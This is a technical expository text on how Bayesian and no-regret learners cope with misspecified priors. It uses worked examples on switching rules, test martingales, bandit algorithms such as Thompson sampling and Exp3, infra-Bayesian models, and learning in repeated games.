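Easley and colleagues fix the number of rounds T in advance and set δ = 1/T. They prove that if the true model is on the list, the learner has probability at least 1 − 1/T of never switching, and its expected regret is at most L nats above the Bayesian's. With the models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, L is 1.6 nats, so the expected regret on the 0.7 coin stays below about 3.2 nats for any T.

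They also prove that on every sequence, whether or not the list is right, the learner's regret is at most the fallback's regret plus b_T + L. If the fallback's regret is of order √T or less, the learner's regret is of order √T times a logarithmic factor, so its regret per round goes to zero.

The bound for every sequence is easy to prove. One round before the switch, the gap between the learner and the fallback is still below the threshold, and a single round adds at most L. After the switch, the two make the same forecasts, so the gap stops changing.

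To show that false switches are rare, Easley and colleagues imagine drawing a model according to the prior weights and generating all the outcomes from it. No forecast then beats the Bayesian's on average, so D_t is never expected to rise. Since D_t also changes by at most L per round, it seldom gets far above L√t. Specifically, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality implies that the chance that D_t is at or above b_t in round t is at most 6δw_min/(π²t²). The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6, so the chance of ever switching is at most δw_min. The true model is drawn with probability at least w_min, so the chance of a switch when it generates the outcomes is at most δ.

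### How late the switch comes

Suppose the 0.7 coin is tossed a million times, the models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 have equal weights, and δ is one in a million. The smallest probability any model gives is 0.1, so L is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The Bayesian falls behind by 0.0282 nats per toss, and D_t reaches the threshold after about 560,000 tosses. By then the learner has lost about 15,770 nats.

If the horizon were shorter than about 550,000 tosses, the learner would never switch and would do exactly as badly as the Bayesian. If the Bayesian lost a tenth as much per toss, the learner would need more than 100 times as many tosses to switch, because the threshold grows roughly as √t.

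The theorem is correct, but its proof uses very little of what the learner knows. It allows every toss to move the gap by 2.3 nats. When the Bayesian forecasts heads with probability 0.8 and the fallback with 0.7, a head lowers the gap by 0.134 nats and a tail raises it by 0.405. If the coin really landed heads 80% of the time, as the Bayesian believes, the gap would fall by an average of 0.026 nats per toss rather than just wander. A fallback that keeps gaining on the Bayesian is therefore much stronger evidence against the prior than the proof assumes.

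### A threshold that does not grow

If the Bayesian and the fallback each start with a dollar, e^(D_t) is the fallback's wealth divided by the Bayesian's. When the Bayesian gives outcome x probability m(x) and the fallback gives it n(x), that outcome multiplies the ratio by n(x)/m(x). Under the Bayesian's own forecast, the average of this factor is the sum of m(x) × n(x)/m(x) over all outcomes, which is the sum of n(x), or one. For example, if there are two outcomes and the forecasters give the first one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.

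A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at one and is never negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. If the chance were higher, someone could stop as soon as the martingale reached c and have more than its starting value on average.

The rest of the argument is the same as before. If the true model is on the list, the chance of ever reaching c is at most 1/(c w_min). To keep this below δ, the learner can set c to 1/(δw_min), which gives the threshold

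ln(1/(δ w_min))

This does not depend on t. In the example it is ln 3,000,000, or 14.9 nats. The Bayesian falls that far behind the true distribution after about 490 tosses. If the fallback is the KT forecaster, which has its own regret, the switch comes after about 610 tosses.

The 14.9 nats are the sum of ln 3 (1.1 nats) and ln 1,000,000 (13.8 nats). A Bayesian whose list contains the truth can be at most 1.1 nats behind the true distribution, and the chance that a fallback ever gets 13.8 nats ahead of the true distribution by luck is at most one in a million.

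Both halves of the theorem still hold with the constant threshold in place of b_t. The bound for every sequence becomes much stronger, because the whole method now has logarithmic regret whenever the fallback does.

The learner can also use a larger δ. Easley and colleagues set it to 1/T because their proof allows for a loss of L nats in every round after a false switch. But the learner follows the fallback after a false switch, which limits the regret. Suppose the list is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and δ is 1/100, so that the threshold is 5.7 nats. With a KT fallback, a false switch leaves the learner with a regret of at most 15 nats over a million tosses. Its probability is at most 1/100, so it adds at most 0.15 nats to the expected regret. With the misspecified list, the same δ would make the learner switch after about 270 tosses instead of about 610.

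### Betting against the prior

Statisticians use the same ratio to test hypotheses. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) defines a test martingale as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar, never risks more than that, and bets at the odds implied by a hypothesis. If the gambler becomes very rich, the hypothesis looks doubtful. The paper traces the idea to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, which introduced martingales into probability theory. In the switching rule, the hypothesis is the Bayesian's whole prior, and the fallback is the gambler who bets against it.

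Shafer and colleagues distinguish the gambler's present wealth from the highest level it has reached. One divided by the present wealth is a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data support the hypothesis over an alternative. Statisticians now call the wealth itself an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis is true. The highest level exaggerates the evidence, because the gambler may since have lost the money, but Ville's inequality limits the exaggeration. One divided by the highest level is a valid, though perhaps conservative, p-value.

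The learner switches permanently the first time the ratio reaches the threshold, so whether it switches depends on the highest level the ratio reaches. The learner can check the ratio after every toss without raising the chance of a false alarm above δ. The earlier test that counted heads required choosing in advance when to look.

The test can detect only errors that the fallback exploits. If a machine alternates heads and tails and the Bayesian forecasts 0.5, a KT fallback never gets ahead, so the learner stays with the Bayesian and misses the pattern.

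### Splitting the money

The learner can avoid choosing a threshold altogether. It puts half of its starting money in an account that follows the Bayesian and half in an account that follows the fallback, and never moves money between them. Its final wealth is then at least half of what it would have had with the better one alone. In terms of loss,

learner's regret ≤ the smaller of the two regrets + ln 2

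This is the same ln(1/w) bound, applied to two learners instead of two models. It holds on every sequence and doesn't require a horizon, a δ or a limit on the loss in a round. The learner's regret stays below a constant on average if the list is right, and is logarithmic if the list is wrong but the fallback has logarithmic regret.

The next table gives each method's regret, in nats, against a fixed forecast of 0.7 over a million tosses. The tosses are 70% heads throughout, the fallback is KT, and δ is one in a million.

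| Method | Models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 | Models 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian alone | 1.1 | 28,169 |
| KT forecaster alone | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Switch at the growing threshold | 1.1 | about 15,780 |
| Switch at the constant threshold | 1.1 | 22 |
| Split the money equally | 1.8 | 7.8 |

The difference is clear in a market where a learner with the misspecified list trades against a KT forecaster with the same starting wealth. If the learner splits its money, it always keeps at least a third of their combined wealth. If it instead switches at the growing threshold, it stops falling behind once it has switched, so it survives by the formal definition, but with only about one part in 10^6,850 of the wealth.

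Someone who trusts the list can give the fallback less initial weight. If the fallback gets one part in three million, the learner loses at most 0.0000003 nats more than the Bayesian and at most 14.9 nats more than the fallback. The 14.9 nats equal the constant threshold in the example above. Under log loss, a switching learner accepts a small chance of a false switch without any benefit in return.

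With a KT fallback, the split is Bayesian updating with half of the prior on the list and half on Jeffreys' prior over all biases, much like the enlarged prior in the section on misspecification. But the fallback can be any method that produces forecasts, including a gradient method with no obvious prior.

### Why other losses need other methods

Splitting adds only a constant to the loss because log loss is mixable. The loss in the guessing game is not mixable, so the learner can't merge the Bayesian's and the fallback's guesses in the same way.

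*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2014) explains why running exponential weights with the Bayesian and the fallback as its two actions fails as a substitute. One of the two may have almost no regret even though both make mistakes about half the time. The guarantee for combining them then allows an extra loss of order √T over T rounds, which is much larger than that small regret. Over 10,000 rounds, the best bound for exponential weights with two actions is about 59 mistakes, while a Bayesian with the right model may have a regret of only one or two.

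The learner can do better by treating the two unequally. Sani, Neu and Lazaric, in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, take a safe learner A and a benchmark B, which may be any strategy, and call their method (A,B)-Prod. Here A is the fallback and B is the Bayesian. With losses between 0 and 1 and a learning rate η of at most 1/2, the method works as follows:

- The Bayesian's weight is 1 − η and never changes.
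- The fallback's weight starts at η. After each round, the learner multiplies it by 1 + η × (Bayesian's loss − fallback's loss).
- In each round, the learner follows the fallback with a probability equal to the fallback's share of the total weight, and otherwise follows the Bayesian.

This too has a betting interpretation. The learner keeps 1 − η dollars in cash and, in every round, stakes a fraction η of its remaining money on the fallback beating the Bayesian. If s is the fallback's share of the total weight and d the difference in losses, the learner's expected loss is s × d below the Bayesian's, and the total weight grows by a factor of 1 + ηsd. The logarithm of this factor is at most ηsd. The total starts at one and can't fall below the cash, so adding up the rounds gives

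learner's total loss − Bayesian's total loss ≤ ln(1/(1 − η)) / η

For η up to 1/2, the right-hand side is at most 2 ln 2, or 1.4 mistakes, however long the sequence.

Under (A,B)-Prod, if the fallback gains a point on the Bayesian in one round and loses it in the next, its weight changes by a factor of (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², which is below one. A fallback that only keeps pace with the Bayesian therefore loses influence. Under exponential weights, its weight would return to its starting value, and the learner would keep dividing its guesses between the two. Sani and colleagues ran both versions on four artificial sequences of 2,000 rounds. On the two where the benchmark had constant regret and the safe learner's regret kept growing, (A,B)-Prod eventually matched the benchmark's performance, while the version with exponential weights did about as badly as the safe learner.

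The guarantee relative to the fallback is weaker. If C is a known upper limit on the Bayesian's total loss and η is (1/2)√(ln C / C), the learner's regret is at most the fallback's plus 2√(C ln C). For 10,000 tosses and C = 10,000, the added term is 607 mistakes. Suppose the Bayesian is Massari and Newton's learner, who always guesses tails on the 0.7 coin and makes about 7,000 mistakes instead of 3,000. With exponential weights as the fallback, (A,B)-Prod makes roughly 3,340 mistakes. Sani and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require a known C.

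*Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) points out that the learner has to know beforehand which of the two may have very low regret. If it assigns the roles wrongly, its regret may be of order √T even though one of them has much less. For a Bayesian with a fallback, the roles are usually clear, since the Bayesian is used in the hope of constant regret. Koolen's *The Pareto Regret Frontier* treats the trade-off more generally, characterising which combinations of regrets a learner can achieve against different experts when its loss is the absolute error.

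### FlipFlop

De Rooij and colleagues' solution, FlipFlop, combines follow-the-leader with AdaHedge, a version of exponential weights that lowers its learning rate when the data prove difficult. Follow-the-leader is exponential weights with an infinite learning rate, so it relies on one option as completely as a Bayesian who has become certain. It does very well when one option has a lower average loss than the rest, because the lead then changes only a few times. *From Many Models, One* (2025), on macroeconomic forecasting, derives regret bounds for follow-the-leader when losses are independent over time and when their dependence fades.

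A single round can determine whether follow-the-leader does very well or very badly. Suppose two options take turns losing a point. If one starts half a point behind, the lead changes every round, and follow-the-leader always picks the option about to lose a point. Over 1,000 rounds, it loses about 500 points more than either option. If one starts with a large enough lead, the lead never changes, and follow-the-leader's regret is half a point. AdaHedge's regret is moderate in both cases, but it keeps growing.

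FlipFlop starts by following the leader, then alternates between that and AdaHedge. In each round it compares its actual loss with the limit in Vovk's definition of a mixable loss, which is the loss it would have had if it could merge the options perfectly. It keeps separate totals of this difference for the rounds spent in each mode. It switches to AdaHedge when the follow-the-leader total exceeds about 1.9 times the AdaHedge total, and switches back when the AdaHedge total exceeds about 1.2 times the follow-the-leader total. This prevents either total from growing much larger than the other.

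FlipFlop's regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow-the-leader plus 3.73, and in the worst case it is still of order √(T ln K), without the extra logarithmic factor in the guarantee for (A,B)-Prod. However, (A,B)-Prod's loss is at most 1.4 more than follow-the-leader's, while FlipFlop's regret may be a multiple of follow-the-leader's. In simulations by Sani and colleagues, who proposed (A,B)-Prod, FlipFlop was slightly better on three of the sequences and (A,B)-Prod was better on the one where the lead kept changing. (A,B)-Prod also accepts any two learners, including a Bayesian one, whereas the analysis of FlipFlop is hard to extend beyond the pair it was built for.

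All of these methods need to know how both learners would have done in every round. Sani and colleagues extend their method to a learner who sees the results of only two options per round, the one it chose and one other, but leave open the case where it sees only one result. Lattimore's *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015) shows that in this case, if a learner choosing among K actions over T rounds guarantees a regret of at most B against one of them, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least of order TK/B. If B stays constant as T grows, the worst-case regret against another action therefore grows in proportion to T.

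### When switching is still useful

Unlike the constant threshold, the growing threshold also works for losses other than log loss, though it seems larger than necessary for log loss itself. The proof requires only that losses are bounded and that the Bayesian takes the best action according to its own forecast. To see why a constant threshold can fail, suppose a coin is fair, the Bayesian knows this and always guesses heads, and the fallback always guesses tails. The difference between their numbers of mistakes is then a fair random walk, which eventually passes any constant. To prevent false switches, the threshold has to grow at least roughly as fast as √t.

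The rule also performs well in the guessing example, where the Bayesian always guesses tails on the 0.7 coin. With two equally weighted models, 10,000 tosses and exponential weights as the fallback, the learner switches after about 510 tosses. It makes about 210 more mistakes in total than someone who always guesses heads, compared with about 340 for (A,B)-Prod. The threshold is less of a problem here because the Bayesian loses 0.4 points per toss and L is one point, whereas in the log-loss example it lost 0.0282 nats per toss and L was 2.3.

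A switch also gives a definite signal that the list of models has failed, with a known chance of a false alarm, so someone can look for better models. The owner of two accounts can get the same information by watching the balances, but has to decide what counts as failure. Once the learner has switched for good, it can stop running the Bayesian method, which saves computation if the models are complicated.

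### Returning to the Bayesian

A permanent switch is a poor choice if the prior is wrong only for a while. Splitting the money once at the start doesn't solve this problem. If the Bayesian loses 0.0282 nats per toss for 250,000 tosses, its account falls about 7,000 nats behind. Even if its forecasts then become perfect, the learner will keep following the fallback almost entirely.

The learner can keep money in both accounts by applying fixed share to them. With a share rate of 1/1,000, neither account starts a round with less than 1/2,000 of the money, so returning to the Bayesian adds at most 7.6 nats to the learner's loss. If one of the two stays better throughout 3,000 tosses, the sharing adds only about 1.5 nats. For guessing and similar losses, FlipFlop already switches back and forth between methods, but de Rooij and colleagues warn that a learner who alternates carelessly may end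 up using each method in exactly the rounds where the other does better.

The Bayesian must also make useful predictions when the learner returns to it. Its weights keep changing while the learner follows the fallback and may become extreme, so it should keep a minimum weight on every model, as in the Robust Bayesian Update.

A learner that has switched to the KT forecaster gains little by switching back if the coin never changes. After 10,000 tosses, the KT forecaster loses only about 0.00005 nats per toss more than someone who knows the coin's bias. Switching back can help much more if the coin changes between biases on the list. In the earlier example with one change of coin, the KT forecaster lost about 355 nats and the Robust Bayesian Update lost at most 17. A learner that had switched permanently to the KT forecaster before the change would miss most of that gain.

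## When actions decide what is observed

A wrong prior does the most damage when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. In the betting examples, every toss tested every model. But a shopkeeper who wrongly believes that a price is bad may never charge it, and so never see the evidence against that belief. Statisticians call such problems bandits, after the slot machine, and call each available action an arm. (The worked examples are again calculations made here.)

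### An arm that the learner never tries

Suppose a safe arm always gives 0.5 points. A risky arm gives one point with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, but a Bayesian learner's prior allows only probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The safe arm is better under both models, so the learner chooses it in every round and gets 0.2 points less on average than the risky arm would give, or 2,000 points less over 10,000 rounds. Both models predict the same result from the safe arm, so the weights on the models never change and the data never contradict the prior.

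If the learner could also see whether the risky arm would have won each round, Bayes' rule would still settle on the model with a win probability of 0.4 and recommend the safe arm. But over 100 rounds the learner would see about 70 wins where that model predicts 40, and could then discard its list of models.

Adding the true model to the list may not help. Suppose the prior gives 0.7 a weight of w and 0.3 the rest. With full observation, a small w adds at most ln(1/w) nats to the log loss. But here, a greedy learner, who always picks the arm with the higher expected payoff, tries the risky arm only if w is above one half. A patient Bayesian would accept a short-term loss to learn, but only if the expected later gain is large enough. The first try loses 0.2 points on average if the arm is bad, and the arm gains at most 0.2 points per round if it is good, so trying it over T rounds can't be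 worthwhile unless wT is at least about one. If w is one in a million and T is 10,000, even a perfect planner never tries the arm, and it loses 2,000 points on average if the arm is good.

Optimistic mistakes lead to smaller losses because they generate data. If the arm's true success probability is 0.3 and the learner starts with a weight of one in a million on 0.3 and the rest on 0.7, it gives up on the arm after about 43 tries on average and loses about 8.5 points.

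A greedy learner can fail even with a good prior. If the true value is 0.7 and the learner starts with slightly more than half the weight on it, the learner still has a 3/7 chance of abandoning the risky arm for good, and a loss on the first try is enough to cause this.

### Cycles and Berk–Nash equilibrium

Acting on a wrong model can also prevent beliefs from settling. *Learning in Mis-specified Models and the Possibility of Cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) describes a seller with a wrong model of demand who never stops changing the price. In a smaller example of how this can happen, a seller charges $1 or $2 each day and has two models of the chance of a sale.

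| | Chance of a sale at $1 | Chance of a sale at $2 | More profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.3 | $1 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | $2 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.3 | $1 |

While the seller charges $1, sales match model A, which gains weight until the seller raises the price. At $2, sales match model B, so A loses weight and the seller lowers the price again. The seller changes the price whenever A's weight crosses one third. In the long run, the seller charges $2 on about 24% of days and loses about five cents a day on average. If the seller could see what would have happened at both prices each day, the evidence would favour B and the price would settle at $1.

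Berk's theorem predicts that a misspecified Bayesian settles on the nearest model, but here the nearest model depends on the price. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point that allows for this. It consists of a belief and a choice of actions, possibly mixed, that satisfy two conditions:

- Every action in use is optimal under the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, averaged over the actions in the proportions in which the learner uses them.

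In the pricing example, neither price alone satisfies both conditions. In the only equilibrium, the price is $2 on 24% of days and A has a weight of one third. The two models then fit the data equally well, and the two prices look equally profitable. In the risky-arm example, always choosing the safe arm is an equilibrium because both models predict its payoff perfectly.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, describe these equilibria as the steady states of misspecified learning and cite several later papers on when beliefs converge. One of these, by Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, shows that an equilibrium is stable if its action is the only optimal one under every belief over the best-fitting models. Stable here means that, for any probability below one, there are starting beliefs from which the learner settles on that action with at least that probability.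 The safe arm meets the condition when the list is 0.3 and 0.4, but not when 0.7 is added, because a learner with enough weight on 0.7 would try the risky arm.

### Thompson sampling and the price of a poor prior

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, makes a Bayesian explore by choosing at random. In each round, the learner

1. draws one model, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights,
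2. chooses the arm that is best under that model, and
3. sees that arm's payoff and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

The learner therefore tries each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. With the list of 0.3 and 0.4, it still never tries the risky arm.

In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) study how regret depends on p, the prior weight of the true model, when there are two arms and two models. Regret is the expected shortfall in points compared with always choosing the better arm. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) if p is small and √((1 − p)T) if p is close to one. The upper bounds assume that a single payoff can't change the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor.

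Their hardest case for a poor prior again has a safe arm and a risky one. The safe arm pays one point with probability 1/2 under both models. The risky arm pays one point with probability 1/2 + Δ under the true model and 1/2 − Δ under the other. At first the learner tries the risky arm in only a fraction p of rounds. At that rate, it tries the arm about pT times in T rounds, and each try provides about 8Δ² nats of evidence. If Δ is 1/√(8pT), the total is about one nat, which is usually too little to overcome the prior. The learner then loses Δ in most of the T rounds, so its regret is of order √(T/p).

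Suppose p is 0.01 and T is 10,000, so that the risky arm pays off with probability 0.535. By a large-sample approximation, Thompson sampling loses about 300 of a possible 354 points. If the learner also saw the risky arm's payoff in every round, it would lose only about 20, and the small prior weight would add at most 4.6 nats to its log loss. Thompson sampling loses much less with a good prior. In the mirror-image problem, where the true model has a prior weight of 0.99 and the risky arm is worse by the same margin, it loses at most 3.5 points.

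The proofs rely on the fact that the expected reciprocal of the true model's weight stays constant. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is therefore at most 1%. Thompson sampling can still take a very long time to find the true model. Liu and Li point out that EXP4, a non-Bayesian bandit version of exponential weights, has the same worst-case dependence on its starting weights, up to logarithmic factors.

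Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider a learner who faces a new problem drawn from some distribution, such as a news site with a new visitor. The right prior is then the distribution from which the problems come. They prove that using a wrong prior changes the expected total reward of Thompson sampling by at most

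2T² × (total variation distance between the priors) × B

where B is the largest possible difference in average payoff between two arms. Each choice has a small chance of going differently under the wrong prior, and a different choice also changes what the learner sees later, which is why T appears squared. They show that for the worst priors nothing better than T² is possible.

If the distance is 0.001 and B is one point, the bound is 0.2 points for 10 rounds, 20 for 100 and 2,000 for 1,000. The last figure is more than the learner could lose. The result is therefore useful for short tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over very long tasks, a Bayesian should find the best policy if the prior gives the true environment even a tiny weight. This requires the learner to keep exploring, which the greedy learner in the first example does not do.

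### Exp3: estimating unseen payoffs

Exp3 extends exponential weights to a learner who sees only the loss of the arm it draws each round, and it needs no model of how the losses are generated. The learner draws arm k with probability p(k), equal to the arm's share of the total weight. It then estimates each arm's loss as the observed loss divided by p(k) for the arm it drew and zero for the rest. For example, an arm with probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.6 gets an estimate of 6 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so its expected estimate is 0.6. The learner then multiplies each arm's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss).

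The proof for exponential weights needs only one change. With full observation, the average squared loss in a round was at most one. For arm k, the squared estimate weighted by p(k) averages

p(k) × p(k) × (loss / p(k))² = loss²

so the sum over all K arms is at most K. The bound becomes

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2

With the best η, this bound is √(2KT ln K), which is √K times the bound with full observation. Over 10,000 rounds, it is about 167 points with two arms and 3,035 with 100 arms. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites results showing that the best achievable worst-case rate is √(KT), so Exp3's rate is worse by only a factor of √(ln K).

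With the safe and risky arms, Exp3 guarantees a smaller loss than the misspecified Bayesian's 0.2 per round for any horizon longer than about 70 rounds. But if the prior was right, exploring loses more than relying on it. Over 10,000 rounds on these arms, Exp3 loses about 90 points, while Thompson sampling with equal weights on 0.7 and 0.3 loses roughly 6. A Bayesian whose list is 0.7 and 0.6 loses nothing because it takes the risky arm from the start.

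### A new worst-case belief in every round

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, keep Bayes' rule but replace the prior in every round. Their method, Adaptive Posterior Sampling, remembers only a probability p(k) for each arm k, which stands for the chance that the arm is the best one. In each round, the learner

1. constructs a joint belief about the model and the best arm, chosen to be as bad as possible for the current probabilities,
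2. draws an arm with those probabilities and sees its payoff, and
3. applies Bayes' rule to the constructed belief, keeps the posterior probability that each arm is best, and discards everything else.

"As bad as possible" means that the belief maximizes

expected regret − (1/η) × expected relative entropy between the new and old arm probabilities

Without the second term, the worst belief would just make the regret large. The second term penalizes beliefs under which the learner would quickly discover its mistake, so the worst belief describes an environment where regret is large and the learner's observations reveal little.

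As in the earlier proofs, the logarithms of the changes in one arm's probability add up to at most ln K. The regret is therefore at most (ln K)/η plus the sum of the maximized values. This holds even if an opponent chooses the payoffs, and the learner doesn't need to think any of the constructed beliefs are true.

If every payoff is zero or one, a belief close to the worst one is good enough and gives a simple formula. When the learner draws an arm with probability p, the arm's new probability is

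- (1 − e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η/p)) after a payoff of one
- (e^η − 1) / (e^(η/p) − 1) after a payoff of zero

The other arms share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Suppose η is 0.1 and the learner draws an arm that had a probability of 1%. A win raises that probability to 9.5%. The original version of Exp3, which estimates gains instead of losses, would raise it to 99.6% after the same win unless the learner enforced some exploration.

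For this simplified method, Xu and Zeevi prove a regret bound of 2√(2(K + 2)T ln K). With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 471 points, worse than Exp3's bound of 167, so the main reason to use the method is its performance in practice. In simulations with 16 arms, it did about as well as Thompson sampling when the payoff probabilities were fixed. It beat Exp3 when the payoffs came from the brightness of 16 lines across a Jackson Pollock painting. When the arms changed three times, it roughly matched a version of Thompson sampling that was given the restart times.

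These are a few artificial tests, and the best η differed between them. The method also loses most of the benefit of a good prior. A learner can start with unequal arm probabilities, but can't carry over a belief about how the arms are related, because it discards its beliefs about models after every round.

### Models that leave some outcomes open

The learner can also use less specific models. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a model assigns to each action a set of probability distributions instead of one. Nature may pick any distribution in the set and may change its pick each round in response to what has happened. The learner judges an action by its worst expected payoff over the set.

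To update, the learner multiplies each distribution by the probability it gave to the observation, as in Bayes' rule, and also keeps a record of the payoff expected in the cases that did not occur. Suppose a light is bright with probability 0.9 under distribution A and 0.1 under B, and the learner gets 0.5 points if it is dark. If it is bright, action X pays 1 under A and 0 under B, while action Y pays 0.4 under both. Before seeing the light, the learner compares two plans:

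- X if the light is bright: 0.95 under A and 0.45 under B, so 0.45 at worst.
- Y if the light is bright: 0.41 under A and 0.49 under B, so 0.41 at worst.

X is the better plan. If the learner then saw a bright light and compared only the worst cases from that point on, it would switch to Y, which guarantees 0.4 instead of 0. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original totals, so the learner stays with X. When each set contains a single distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

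*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version, for small problems. The test was a choice between two arms, where the arm that gave rewards more often could be a trap with a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian learner guarded against the trap without assigning it a probability. When 99% of the test worlds had a trap, its median regret was 9.6 points, the same as for a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. A greedy Bayesian that put the chance of a trap at 1% had a median regret of 610. But when only 1% of the worlds had a trap, the infra-Bayesian learner's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the right prior.

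Guarding against the worst case can also bring back the original problem. In another of their tests, the first arm's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8. Either chance could change every round. The learner always chose the second arm, even if the first kept paying more. By the same rule, a learner who allows for any chance from 0.3 to 0.7 on our risky arm would choose the safe arm forever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear.

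The learner can do better with several such models and a method that has low regret against each true one. Suppose the risky arm's average reward in every round is at least 0.3 under one model and at least 0.6 under another. If the actual average is 0.7, both models are true, and the second implies that the learner could be sure of averaging 0.6 per round. A learner with low regret against the second model must eventually leave the safe arm, even though neither model specifies 0.7. But the guarantee is only for 0.6, so the learner may still earn 0.1 less per round than someone who knows the arm's average reward.

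*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds of this kind. The method forecasts the outcome of each action, then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that balance expected reward against potential information. The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market with one bettor per model, who profits if the model is true and the forecast falls outside the model's set. With N models, the total forecasting error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, similar to the Bayesian's bound.

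The market also needs a bettor who bets against high rewards. If a true model specifies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model even when the actual reward is 0.8. The extra bettor profits from such overestimates, which limits their total to order √T.

For a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), where one factor of H comes from a different reward scale. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. For robust linear bandits, the setting of Kosoy's earlier work, they reduce the bound's dependence on Z, the dimension of the model class, from Z² to Z.

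The true environment must still be consistent with at least one model on the list. If the risky arm sometimes drops to 0.5, the model that gives it a minimum of 0.6 is false, and the guarantee relative to that model no longer applies. The upper and lower bounds also don't match, and Appel and Kosoy give no efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses the computational problem. It also notes that the learner's target, the worst-case value of the true model, is easier to reach than the best choice in hindsight.

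## When the environment is other players who learn

In a repeated game, each player's environment includes opponents who are learning about that player. A Bayesian who gives some prior weight to the opponents' actual strategies will learn to predict them. But those strategies depend on how the opponents learn, and a list of plausible strategies usually leaves out the best responses of the people who use it. No-regret methods need no such list, but they lead to a weaker kind of equilibrium and ignore how an opponent might react. (The worked examples are again calculations made here.)

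### A grain of truth

A strategy in a repeated game gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who know their own payoffs, hold beliefs about each other's strategies and maximize their expected discounted payoff. They prove that if the beliefs are compatible with the actual strategies, the players learn to predict each other and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

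Compatible here means absolutely continuous, meaning that every event with positive probability under actual play also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. The simplest way to meet this condition is a grain of truth, where each player's prior puts positive weight on the opponents' actual strategies.

The first half of the theorem follows from the ln(1/w) bound, which holds even if the opponent reacts to the learner. If the opponent's actual strategy has a prior weight of one in a million, the learner's forecasts of the opponent's moves lose at most 13.8 nats in total, in expectation. By Pinsker's inequality, each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more loses at least 0.02 nats, so the learner makes at most about 690 such forecasts on average, however long the game lasts.

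The condition is sufficient but not necessary. As in the coin example, a learner with a uniform prior over all biases learns to predict an opponent who plays heads with probability 0.7 in every round, even though the prior assigns probability zero to that exact bias.

A small class of strategies can meet the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any one round by defecting. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the example of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A Bayesian who considers only these strategies has a best response among them. Two such players therefore eventually either both cooperate forever or both defect forever. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and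 then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

### Why a longer list does not help

No learner can predict every opponent, because for any learner there is an opponent who always chooses the action the learner considers less likely. A prior therefore has to favour some strategies, and *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that optimal strategies then tend not to be among them.

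He uses matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. The matcher wins a dollar if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomize 50/50 in every round. Suppose each player's prior covers three strategies for the opponent: always heads, always tails and 50/50. Either player could learn to predict any of these. But none of them is a best response to this prior, because a player who sees heads in the first round should bet on more heads.

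Suppose the matcher opens with heads and the mismatcher with tails. One optimal strategy for the matcher is to copy the opponent's first move forever, and one for the mismatcher is to do the opposite of it forever. Both then play tails from the second round on, and the mismatcher loses a dollar per round. The mismatcher has seen heads followed by tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it is certain that the matcher randomizes, even though the matcher is completely predictable. Under that belief every move is equally good, and nothing that happens later can change the belief, so the mismatcher has no reason to stop playing tails.

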